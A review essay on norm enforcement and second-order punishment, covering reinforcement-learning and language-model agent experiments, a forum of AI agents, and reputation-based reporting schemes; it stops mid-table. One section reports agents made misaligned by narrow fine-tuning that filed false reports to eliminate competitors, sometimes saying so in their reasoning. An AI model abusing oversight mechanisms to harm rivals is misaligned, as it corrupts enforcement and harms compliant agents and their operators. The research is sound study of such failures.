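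In one of the two test games, 16 agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best by planting only one. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and could turn grey when it ate, so others could recognise agents that weren't planting.

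Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more on average than groups without it, even after subtracting losses from punishment. They shot at least as often as the other groups, and more often in the second game, which was about cleaning up pollution, so the improvement must have come from choosing targets better.

The colour a group settled on depended on accidents early in training. If the agents happened to plant blue and punish those that didn't, their classifiers learned to approve of blue, and the group could keep planting it. Several groups ended up growing mostly blue, even though a field of red berries would have given half the agents twice as much per berry and the other half the same. Vinitsky and colleagues add that in some games their method might produce only harmful or unfair norms.

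In the main experiments, the researchers froze the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that agents stopped doing what the group punished, so the classifiers saw no more examples and forgot how to recognise it. Another is that agents still occasionally shot cooperators while exploring, and the classifiers learned from those mistakes. Freezing prevents both problems, but if circumstances change, the agents are left with an outdated definition of a violation.

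Agents that learned only from sanctions they witnessed earned less than agents with access to everyone's sanctions, but more than agents with no classifier.

*Reading the Room* (2026) studies the same question in language models, which already know many human norms. To separate learning from prior knowledge, it uses 48 invented or arbitrary rules, such as writing more than 400 words. A model has to infer each rule from how a community enforces it.

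### Making similar agents punish alike

Dong and colleagues counter the learning gradient against punishing by making agents that act alike also reward and punish alike. They call this homophily, after the human tendency to associate with similar people. It resembles the link in Axelrod's program, where an agent could not become more lenient towards bystanders without also becoming more lenient towards defectors.

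One version of the one-round game added a 20% chance that whichever of contributors and punishers were fewer would switch to the behaviour of the larger group. Universal punishment became stable again, and populations reached it from a wider range of starting points than with the metanorm. But this pressure works against punishers when they are outnumbered, as copying the majority does in Henrich and Boyd's model.

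For longer games, Dong and colleagues gave each agent two networks, one for acting in the world and one for deciding whether to reward or punish each of the others. Giving another agent a point or taking one away lowered the agent's own score by only 0.1. An extra training term pushed the second network to treat others as similar agents did. In Cleanup, a game where agents must clear waste from a river before apples will grow, groups trained with this term learned to cooperate steadily. When the term was removed, earnings dropped sharply, especially in larger groups, and the rewards that cleaners received kept rising and falling.

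The stable groups relied mainly on rewards. In one group of five, three agents ate apples and rewarded the other two for cleaning. Agents had also punished those that stood beside the waste without cleaning it, but this was less prominent by the end.

The second network ignored any rewards and punishments that the agent itself received. When Dong and colleagues included them, agents learned to reward one another constantly, whatever the others were doing. Leaving them out prevented this, but it also means an agent fined for failing to punish would not learn to punish more. To make a metanorm work, a designer could count the fines and ignore only the rewards, but agents would then also learn from retaliation, which would teach them to punish less.

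## Language-model agents that can punish each other

The reinforcement-learning agents described above mostly learned to punish because their designers made punishing worthwhile. Language-model agents may give up some of their own payoff to punish others even without that incentive. Researchers have started to test whether they do, whether groups that can punish cooperate more, and whether agents also punish those who fail to punish a violation. The results vary greatly between models, and most of the models tested are already out of date.

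### Axelrod's game as a conversation

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* comes closest to repeating Axelrod's simulation with language models. Its seven agents ran on a January 2024 version of GPT-4. Each agent could take a test honestly and score 50 points on average, or cheat and score about 30 more. The program then revealed the scores and who had cheated, and the agents took turns discussing them. A speaker could name the next speaker or punish someone. Punishment took 20 points from the speaker and 90 from the target, ten times the amounts in Axelrod's simulation. The target's loss was about three times the gain from cheating.

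The agents did punish each other even though doing so left them worse off, but the scores for boldness and vengefulness in their prompts encouraged it. The researchers ran ten discussions of up to 21 turns for each combination of low (1 to 3) and high (5 to 7) scores. Agents punished often only when both scores were high. Results varied even among those groups, with everyone punishing everyone else in one discussion and nobody punishing in two.

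Some agents also punished the punishers. In two discussions, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat punished the honest agent in return, apparently to protect agents that used the same strategy. In two others, nearly everyone had cheated, and the agents punished those who punished cheating because they saw such punishers as disrupting order. The researchers call this a metanorm. It is second-order punishment, but it protected the violators, which is the opposite of what Axelrod's metanorm does.

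The payoffs may explain why. In Axelrod's game, each violation takes a point from every other agent, so if all 20 agents break the norm, each loses a net 16 points. The payoffs listed for the GPT-4 version include no such loss. Seven cheats who didn't punish one another would average about 80 points each, compared with 50 for seven honest agents. An agent that punished cheating in a group of cheats was therefore punishing behavior that benefited the whole group. The experiment can't show how the same agents would have treated cheating that made the group poorer.

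The researchers also let boldness and vengefulness evolve for 40 generations. In each generation, the two highest scorers left two copies each, the two lowest left none, and one agent chosen at random got a new random value for one trait. The averages of both traits circled around the middle of the scale, and punishment rose before it settled. Random change probably explains part of this, because it replaced about 7% of all trait values in each generation, more than twice the share that mutated in Axelrod's program, and so kept pulling the averages back towards the middle. In a further experiment, they replaced the trait values with short written personalities. Cheating became common in one of the five runs, while in two others selection quickly removed the cheats.

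### Punishing on instruction

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with a separate stage for punishing non-punishers. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B met in groups of four at a café or a pub. Each could order a cheap meal or an expensive one that it preferred. Because the group split the bill equally, the other three agents paid three quarters of the price of an expensive meal.

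The agents followed four strategies adapted from Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model:

- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, then orders the cheap one from then on.
- A punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes those who don't.
- A moralist does the same, but also punishes agents that fail to punish, including those that spare a non-punisher.

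The prompts told each agent which strategy to follow. The agents always chose the right meal for their strategy and very reliably identified whom to punish. This shows that a 2024 model could apply a metanorm, even its recursive part, when the prompt spelled it out, but not that the model would have adopted one on its own.

After each meal, every agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and switched to the other's strategy with probability

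1/(1 + e^−*d*),

where *d* is how far ahead the other agent was. An agent three points behind would switch 95% of the time, and an agent with an equal payoff half the time. The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, with two starting populations and three settings for the penalty.

| Target's loss compared with punisher's | Starting with 3 moralists, 2 punishers, 2 reluctant, 1 easy-going | Starting with 2 moralists, 2 punishers, 3 reluctant, 1 easy-going |
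|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators dominate | Reluctant cooperators dominate |
| 3 to 1 | Moralists and punishers remain | All become moralists |
| 6 to 1 | All become moralists | Moralists and punishers remain |

When the prompts gave no amounts, the language model decided how much each side lost, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues suspect that it made the penalties too mild to deter anyone. With fixed penalties, the reluctant cooperators disappeared. Doubling the penalty then had opposite effects in the two populations, but chance can explain that. Once nobody orders the expensive meal, moralists and punishers behave identically and earn the same, so an agent that compares itself with one of the other type has a 50% chance of switching. With eight agents, either type can soon disappear by chance. Every simulation included moralists, so the results can't show whether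 punishing non-punishers added anything to ordinary punishment.

### Choosing whether to allow sanctions

Letting the agents choose whether to have sanctions is more revealing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a 2006 experiment in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose a group and then decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to its pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it among the group's members. In the group with sanctions, each member had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent could add one to another member's payoff or take three from it. The prompts explained the rules but did not tell the agents what to aim for.

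The table shows five of the nine model versions in the study, with the human results for comparison.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
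| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence or simply favour positive interactions. Rewards are also better for the group than punishments in this game, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target.

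The payoffs suggest that some models still punished a fair amount. Without punishment, agents that contribute an average of *c* tokens each earn an average of 40 + 0.6*c*, whatever rewards they give. The Llama agents should have averaged about 51 tokens a round but earned roughly 4 fewer, which is the effect of about one token of punishment per agent per round. The GPT-4o agents contributed 5 tokens less than the Llama agents but earned slightly more, because they hardly punished anyone. So at least some language-model agents will pay to punish without being told to be vengeful, though punishment was a small part of what they did.

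It is harder to tell whether the sanctions made anyone cooperate. The models that joined the group with sanctions generally contributed more, but they may have joined because they were already inclined to cooperate. The agents running o3-mini on its medium setting always chose that group but contributed only about half their tokens.

The study compares ordinary models with reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Agents running o1-mini contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of cases, and one explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". None of the four ordinary models ever contributed so little. The researchers also changed the game's parameters and presented it as a story, but only with Llama and o1-mini, and the pattern was much the same. They ran two of the five reasoning versions, o1-preview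 and o3-mini on its high setting, only once each.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. Later evidence doesn't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, including recent ones such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, in six games. On a scale from 0 for the best group outcome to 1 for the selfish one, models with a thinking mode scored only 0.02 higher than the rest, a difference well within the margin of uncertainty. Larger models tended to cooperate more, but none had more than 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models could behave differently.

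### Groups with and without punishment

Comparing the same agents with and without the option to punish is a better test of its effect. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made this comparison in the public goods game that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had used in 16 cities. All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Several newer generations of Qwen have since come out, and Kumar and colleagues tested some of them.

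| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without punishment (of 20) | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Punishment slightly lowered the agents' final contributions at every size. In the human data that Teo used for comparison, it raised them from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Without punishment, people's contributions collapsed over the ten rounds while the agents' stayed level or rose, which explains part of the difference.

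Misdirected punishment could also have played a part. Agents using models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished higher contributors more, as some people do. Agents using the largest model tended to punish low contributors instead, but their contributions still didn't rise. Revenge doesn't seem to explain the misdirected punishment, because agents that had just been punished more did not clearly punish more afterwards. However, the program that read the agents' answers recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number. This understates the amount of punishment and could also hide a weak tendency to retaliate.

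Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" itself discouraged the agents. Four sets of prompts described the same sanction as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. No label consistently produced the highest or lowest contributions, and Teo concludes that contributions fell because sanctions take tokens from agents, whatever the sanction is called.

The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the final contribution was 5.9 tokens when the prompt said "points" and 10.7 when it said "punishment", a gap about twice as large as any effect of punishment in the table. With the 7-billion-parameter model and the word "fee", contributions reached 16.0, slightly more than without any sanction. Researchers who tested only one wording could therefore have concluded that sanctions help, do nothing or do considerable harm.

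Kumar and colleagues found no benefit from punishment either. In one of their games, ten agents in two groups of five share a pool of 100 tokens. Each can take up to 10, and the program triples whatever is left and divides it equally among all ten. Each token an agent takes reduces every agent's share by 0.3, so the agent that takes it comes out 0.7 ahead. In a second version, agents can also spend one token to take two away from a member of their own group.

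Agents' choices were slightly closer to the selfish outcome with sanctions than without, by about 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, even though enforcement should have been easy in this second version. An agent that takes 10 tokens instead of none gains 7, but it loses 8 if its four groupmates each spend one token to punish it. If it then stops taking tokens, each groupmate gains 3 in every later round, and the game lasted five rounds. Agents could not punish anyone in the other group, so they may have seen little point in restraining members of their own.

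### A lake without stated payoffs

The agents in these games know exactly what each choice earns, and they may recognise the game from their training data. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that fish in a shared lake and must work out the consequences of their choices for themselves. Each agent decides how hard to fish, eats a fixed amount and may punish another agent at a loss to itself. The agents also learn how some of the others have fared, and they propose and vote on a rule for the whole group, such as a limit on fishing. A run ends when the fish run out or an agent starves.

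The researchers first ran the simulation with simple programmed agents. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the fish ran out sooner. In their tests with language models, they removed the information about others' success and the vote on a rule, but not punishment, and measured how long groups running DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B survived.

| What the agents had | Average survival, in rounds (at most 50) |
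|---|---|
| A vote on a shared rule | 27.1 |
| Information about others' success | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Agreeing on a rule helped much more than watching successful neighbours, which can lead agents to copy whoever is currently overfishing. These results don't measure what punishment added. Punishment could even have shortened some runs, because a fine reduces the wealth an agent lives on, and a run ends as soon as one agent starves.

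The main simulations covered seven models, most of which now have newer replacements. In a lake where fish multiplied quickly, DeepSeek-R1 groups often survived all 50 rounds, while groups running Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. Because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, its result is further evidence against a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. Gupta and colleagues attribute its success to exploring more. It adjusted its fishing targets as it learned about the lake, whereas GPT-4o barely changed its targets.

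### Paying for sanctions in a market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) looked for second-order free riding in a simulated market. Its 18 traders ran on DeepSeek-V3, a December 2024 model that DeepSeek has since replaced. Each trader could make only one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two, so it had to barter. A trader lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it received and needed. Traders could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted them to maximise their own totals and told them that they owed the others no cooperation.

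In the version with sanctions, a trader could give up 1 point to deduct 3 from any other trader. The target did not learn who had punished it, but everyone heard that a sanction had taken place. After 50 rounds, the researchers started adding programmed cheats, which made up nearly half the market by the end. The table gives the average points per honest trader in each period, with sanctions and with communication alone.

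| Version | Rounds 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

Costly sanctions ranked last among the eight arrangements in the study. Ng and Shen conclude that each trader left the sanctioning to others, as the second-order free-rider problem predicts.

The totals don't fit that explanation very well. If every trader had left the sanctioning to others, nobody would have lost points to it, and the market should have done about as well as the one with communication alone, but it did 43% worse. Most of the gap arose in the first 50 rounds, before the cheats arrived, when traders earned 2.6 fewer points each per round. Since every point spent on a sanction destroys four in total, traders could have lost this much by each spending about two thirds of a point per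 round on punishing one another. The problem may therefore have been too much punishment rather than too little. Traders could also have made fewer deals because they feared sanctions, or the gap could be due to chance, since each arrangement was run only once. A count of who sanctioned whom, and for what, would help to decide between these explanations.

### The missing test of the metanorm

Almost none of this research tests whether language-model agents punish non-punishers. The GPT-4 agents in the version of Axelrod's game were free to do so, but the episodes the researchers describe involve agents punishing punishers. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' moralists punished non-punishers because their prompts told them to.

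The other experiments were not designed to test second-order punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new labels every round, so they could not punish a particular agent for its inaction in an earlier round. Teo's agents chose whom to punish from a list of contributions, which did not show who had punished whom. In Kumar and colleagues' game, agents could sanction one another for taking too much, but they had no later stage in which to respond to those sanctions. Traders in Ng and Shen's market could in principle have punished inaction, but the study reports only the resulting payoffs.

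Kamei and colleagues' experiment, in which three observers could fine two players and then one another, would be easy to repeat with agents. If the agents have a metanorm, observers who spare a defector should receive more fines than those who punish it. Removing the stage where observers fine one another for half the groups would show whether the threat of those fines makes observers more willing to punish the players.

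Two more versions of the experiment would make the result easier to interpret. In one, the rule that observers enforce would make everybody poorer, which would show whether the agents' willingness to punish depends on what the rule does. The other would describe the same payoffs in an unfamiliar setting and in several wordings, since the models' training data may include these experiments and Teo's labels affected the results so much. The prompts should leave out words like "vengeful", or the experiment will again measure how well a model follows instructions.

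### What models expect people to do

Some research uses "metanorm" more broadly, to mean any expectation about how people respond to a broken rule. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models share people's expectations. They collected 450 everyday violations from Reddit, such as wearing a friend's underwear, and asked 871 people how the violator's family and close friends, acquaintances and strangers would react. Six models answered the same questions: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. The first three were among the strongest available at the time, but their makers have since released newer ones.

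People expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22% of their answers, acquaintances in 38% and strangers in 60%. The models predicted sanctions in many cases where people expected inaction. The open models predicted gossip especially often, while the commercial models came closer to people's expectation that strangers would do nothing.

The models averaged about 0.8 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect when they predicted whether family and close friends would impose a sanction, but only 0.48 for strangers. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models moved from gossip towards open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

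Rai and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from writing that contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, or that later training rewarded clear moral judgments. The people in the study might also overestimate how often others punish, in which case the models exaggerate that error.

These models were only predicting sanctions among people and gave up nothing by answering, so the results don't conflict with the preference for rewards that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found in older models. The results do suggest that agents could go wrong in a group, because an agent that expects others to punish every minor lapse may join in to avoid standing out, much as the false enforcers did in Willer and colleagues' experiments.

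### Warnings on Moltbook

Researchers can observe agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its members run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf and check the forum every few hours. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to see how agents respond when others tell them to do something.

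Manik and Wang classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt action, because they contained words such as "run", "should" or "steps". Most replies to both kinds of post were neutral, and few were hostile. But replies to the posts likely to prompt action more often contained a warning, such as "unsafe" or "don't do this". They interpret this as a simple form of social regulation without human moderators.

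Their method can't fully support that reading. A post counted as an instruction if it contained a single listed word, so a post about what its author should have done yesterday would count. The keywords for warnings have a similar weakness, because "this isn't risky" contains the same word as an objection. Posts about running software also naturally lead to talk of safety, even among agents that approve of them. The data don't show whether any agent followed an instruction or dropped it after a warning.

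A warning is also not necessarily a sanction, since it may not lower the other agent's payoff. It could still matter, because most of the punishment Wiessner recorded among Bushmen was verbal too. Agents also enforce norms by talking in the simulation from *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024). One of them, a seasoned smoker, gradually accepted a rule against smoking indoors and later reminded another agent of it. However, this behaviour was built in, because the simulation prompts agents to look for conduct that conflicts with their norms and decide whether to speak up.

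On Moltbook, it isn't clear which messages agents posted on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes a security failure that let people post as any agent, and cites an estimate that about 17,000 people ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. To distinguish autonomous accounts from human-directed ones, Li measured how regularly each account posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post will disturb the pattern. Of 7,807 accounts with enough posts to judge, 27% looked autonomous, 37% looked human-directed, and the rest fell in between.

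Li used this measure to trace six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of machine consciousness and a religion devoted to crustaceans. Three began with accounts that posted irregularly, one with a mixed account, and two with accounts that had too few posts to classify. None came from a clearly autonomous agent. Earlier investigations that Li cites reported that some of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

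This is good reason to distrust the famous examples, though irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved. The measure divides the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, and a result above 1 counts as a sign of human direction. Moltbook once went offline for 44 hours. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one 44-hour gap from the outage would score about 1.5 without any human interference, so the calculation has to exclude such interruptions.

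The replies raise similar doubts. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, apparently as part of a coordinated operation. If Manik and Wang's smaller sample contains similar accounts, a few owners' wording could change how often warnings appear. A comparison that included only accounts that post regularly, and counted each one once, would be more informative.

Agents on the forum also rarely formed the lasting relationships that enforcement usually needs. *Agents in the Wild* reports that only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocated across 27,269 agents, and that posts meant to manipulate other agents attracted six times as much engagement as ordinary ones. To punish another agent for failing to object to a dangerous instruction, an agent would have to know that the other had seen it, and agents have little chance to learn this on a forum where they seldom meet the same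 partner twice.

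## Reports, reputations and central authorities as alternatives

A group can also enforce its rules without knowing who saw a violation and did nothing. Its members can refuse to help violators, pay an authority in advance, report violations to the platform they use, or leave enforcement to a manager or a computer program.

| Arrangement | Who bears the burden | Who can abuse it | What happens to members that don't help to enforce |
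|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help | The violator, and the group through lost help | Anyone who can spoil another's reputation | They waste effort on violators |
| Authority paid in advance | Every member, even when nobody breaks a rule | Whoever runs the authority | It fines them, or it collapses |
| Reports to a platform | The platform, which checks the reports | Agents that accuse competitors falsely | Nothing |
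| Elected manager | The manager, unless the group pays a salary | The manager, and agents that trade votes | Nothing, though a lax manager may lose an election |
| Automatic enforcement | The operator | Whoever writes the rules, and agents that learn to stay just inside them | Members have no part in enforcement |

### Refusing to help

In the public goods game, a player must give up tokens to fine a free rider, whereas refusing a free rider a favour saves effort. Panchanathan and Boyd built a model on this difference in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004). The model combines a collective project with indirect reciprocity, in which people keep a good reputation by helping others so that they get help when they need it.

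Members of a group of *n* first decide whether to contribute to the project, which leaves each contributor *C* worse off. In each round that follows, one randomly chosen member needs help, and every other member can give it a benefit of *b* at a loss of *c*. After each round, another follows with probability *w*. Members with the strategy "Shunner" contribute to the project, help anyone in good standing and refuse everyone else. A member that didn't contribute stays in bad standing permanently. A contributor that fails to help someone in good standing loses its good standing until it next helps.

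In a group of Shunners, free riding on the project is a losing choice if

[(*n* − 1)/*n*] × [(1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)] × (*b* − *c*)(1 − *we*) > *C*,

where *e* is the probability that a member fails to help by accident. In one of Panchanathan and Boyd's examples, groups have 100 members, *b* is 2, *c* is 1, *e* is 5%, and *w* is 0.95, which gives 20 rounds on average. A Shunner then gains about 17.9 from mutual help, far more than the 5 it gives up by contributing.

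The second-order free rider in this model contributes but still helps members in bad standing. It does worse than a Shunner because it loses *c* each time it helps one. Even when everyone contributes, accidents keep putting a few members in bad standing, and Shunners save *c* by refusing to help them. In most models of costly punishment, accidents instead hurt punishers, who lose payoff whenever someone makes a mistake. Shunning still lowers the group's total payoff, because each refusal deprives one member of 2 and saves another only 1.

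Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out members that contribute to the project and then refuse to help anyone, and showed that cooperation breaks down in a simplified version of the model once such members appear. The objection looks weaker against the full model because, with the numbers above, a member that never helped would receive only about 1.9 from the others, nearly all of it in the first round, before it lost its standing.

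That answer relies on everyone noticing each refusal and knowing whether the member refused deserved help. Panchanathan and Boyd assume that all members know one another's history and never disagree about it. When members know less, one that refuses to help a violator looks the same as one that refuses to help a deserving member, much as B's fine looked like an attack to bystanders who had missed A's violation. The second-order problem then becomes getting someone to keep accurate records.

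Exclusion can also sustain a useless rule, since the condition does not include the project's benefit to the group. Panchanathan and Boyd point out that the project could even leave the group worse off. Such a rule is hard to reform. If a few members want to preserve a forest that the group has always cleared, the majority will treat them as free riders and stop helping them. Similarly, a few Shunners cannot easily take over a group whose members help one another but ignore the project, because each side puts the other in bad standing and the Shunners lose most of the available help.

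Refusing to help saves nothing when helping is profitable. A trading agent that turns down a good deal because the seller broke a rule loses the profit, while its competitors can take the deal. Boycotts among commercial agents may therefore bring back the second-order free-rider problem that Panchanathan and Boyd's model avoids. Participants in Kiyonari and Barclay's experiments supported those who had rewarded cooperators, which suggests that people are willing to sustain a system of favours, but these participants were not giving up a profitable trade.

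### An authority that everyone pays

Members can also pay for enforcement before they know whether anyone will break the rule, which is called pool punishment. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares it with fines by individual peers. In the model, players may join a public goods game or stay out for a fixed payoff. Those who join may contribute, free-ride, contribute and fine free riders afterwards, or contribute and pay into a punishment fund beforehand. Players copy whoever earns more and occasionally switch strategies at random.

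The simulations use groups of five. Each player can contribute 1, which the game triples and divides among the other four. A player who stays out earns 1. The fund takes 0.7 from each payer and fines each offender 0.7 for every payer in the group. Sigmund and colleagues also derived how common each strategy becomes in the long run if random changes are very rare. The table gives the results for a population of 100.

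| Punishment available | Only free riders face fines | Contributors that don't fund or carry out punishment also face fines |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | One seventh pay into the fund; the rest split equally between other contributors, free riders and players who stay out | Everyone pays into the fund |
| Peer fines only | 94% fine free riders themselves | 94% fine free riders themselves |
| Both | 95% fine free riders themselves | Everyone pays into the fund |

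The fund survives only if it also fines contributors that don't pay into it. Otherwise, a contributor can save 0.7 by not paying and still be protected. With the fine, that contributor loses 2.8 if the four others have paid, which outweighs the saving. The fine is still second-order punishment, but no member has to watch the bystanders.

This prevents the unnoticed drift in vengefulness that undermined Axelrod's metanorm, because a missing payment is visible even if nobody has free-ridden for years. The single payment also covers both kinds of punishment, so a member can't fund fines for free riders without also funding fines for evaders.

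The fee that provides this stability also lowers earnings. When everyone contributes and pays the fee, each player earns 1.3, compared with 2 in a population of peer punishers with nobody to punish. Both kinds of enforcement also depend on the option to stay out, because free riders take over if everyone has to take part.

Antisocial punishment removed the contributors' advantage in Rand and Nowak's optional game, but Sigmund and colleagues left it out. Their fund fines only free riders and evaders, so nobody can use it against contributors. They also don't say how members would set up the fund or who would oversee the people running it. In a real system, an official who controlled the fund could fine opponents or keep the fees, and members who stopped paying in protest would look the same as evaders.

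People do not always choose an authority that punishes tax evaders, even when it would help them. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with different versions. In one, participants could move freely between two communities, and they tended towards the one that spared tax evaders. In another, they voted once for all rounds and had to accept the majority's decision, and they preferred the authority that punished evaders too. According to the Max Planck Society's *Democracy pays*, the groups that chose by vote also cooperated more and earned more. Hilbe's explanation is that people often accept demanding rules if they know that everyone else must follow them.

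The owners of AI agents may face both situations. If they can move an agent to another marketplace at any time, a marketplace that charges for enforcement could lose them to one that doesn't. A binding agreement between marketplaces would work more like the vote. A single operator can avoid the difficulty by deducting the fee from every transaction, so there is no separate payment to evade.

### Reports used against competitors

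Agents on a platform may have no power to fine one another, but they can tell the operator what they have seen. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when some of those agents can't be trusted. They ran simulations of 15 rounds in three environments:

- In the advertising environment, agents post about products on social media and compete for the votes of simulated users. Rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards forbid deceptive claims and discriminatory content.
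- In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request, and simulated users vote for the better answer. Rules adapted from OpenAI's policies forbid harmful content and breaches of privacy.
- In the fishing environment, agents share a lake whose fish can run out. Rules adapted from a United Nations code require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Half the agents were good and half were bad. In the main experiments, all of them ran on a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by training the model further on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the three environments. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The matching good agents had the same amount of extra training on sound advice and secure code. Other bad agents behaved badly because of their prompts,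 which ranged from an order to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon.

At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported, and a removed agent earned nothing more. The retrained bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. In the advertising and chatbot environments, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor. The platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. No one had trained or told these agents to abuse the reporting system.

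In the fishing environment, the same retrained agents made mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that an agent gains by removing any competitor for votes, but in a shared lake it gains most by removing those that overfish. By contrast, agents ordered to win at all costs filed so many false reports there that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Five ways to handle a report

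Ye and Steinhardt compared this first mechanism, which they call Naive, with four others. Under Checked, a small language model examines the reported agent's recent behaviour, and the platform removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation. A reporter whose accusation fails can try again in the next round. Backfire deters this by removing the reporter when the model rejects a report.

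The other two mechanisms keep a reputation score for each reporter. When several agents report the same target, the platform adds up their reputations and runs a check only when the total reaches a threshold. After the check, it raises or lowers the reputation of each agent that contributed a report. An agent's reputation is

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + penalty),

where *v* is the number of its reports that passed a check. The 2 and the 3 act as if every newcomer had already made two accurate reports and one false one. In RepVote, the penalty is simply *f*, the number of reports that failed. In EscRepVote, it is

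*k* × (1 + 2 + ... + *f*),

so each false report counts for more than the last. Ye and Steinhardt set *k* to 3.

A newcomer's reputation starts at 2/3, which is also the threshold, so one report from it is enough to trigger a check. If that report is false, EscRepVote lowers the newcomer's reputation to 2/(3 + 3), or 1/3. A second false report raises the penalty from 3 to 9, and the reputation drops to 2/12, or 1/6. The table shows how hard it is to recover the lost reputation.

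| False reports | Reputation in RepVote | Reputation in EscRepVote | Accurate reports needed to get back to 2/3 in RepVote | In EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

Escalation makes it hard to hide false reports among accurate ones. Suppose an agent files 300 reports, the platform checks them all, and the agent wants to keep its reputation at 2/3 or above. It can include 100 false reports under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote. Escalation can also hurt an honest agent that makes an early mistake. The agent can rebuild its reputation only through reports that the platform checks, and a single report from it no longer triggers a check.

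Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism on how well it removed violators while sparing agents that had followed the rules. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The table gives scores for four of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent.

| Mechanism | Advertising, retrained | Chatbots, retrained | Fishing, retrained | Chatbots, explicitly told to abuse reports |
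|---|---|---|---|---|
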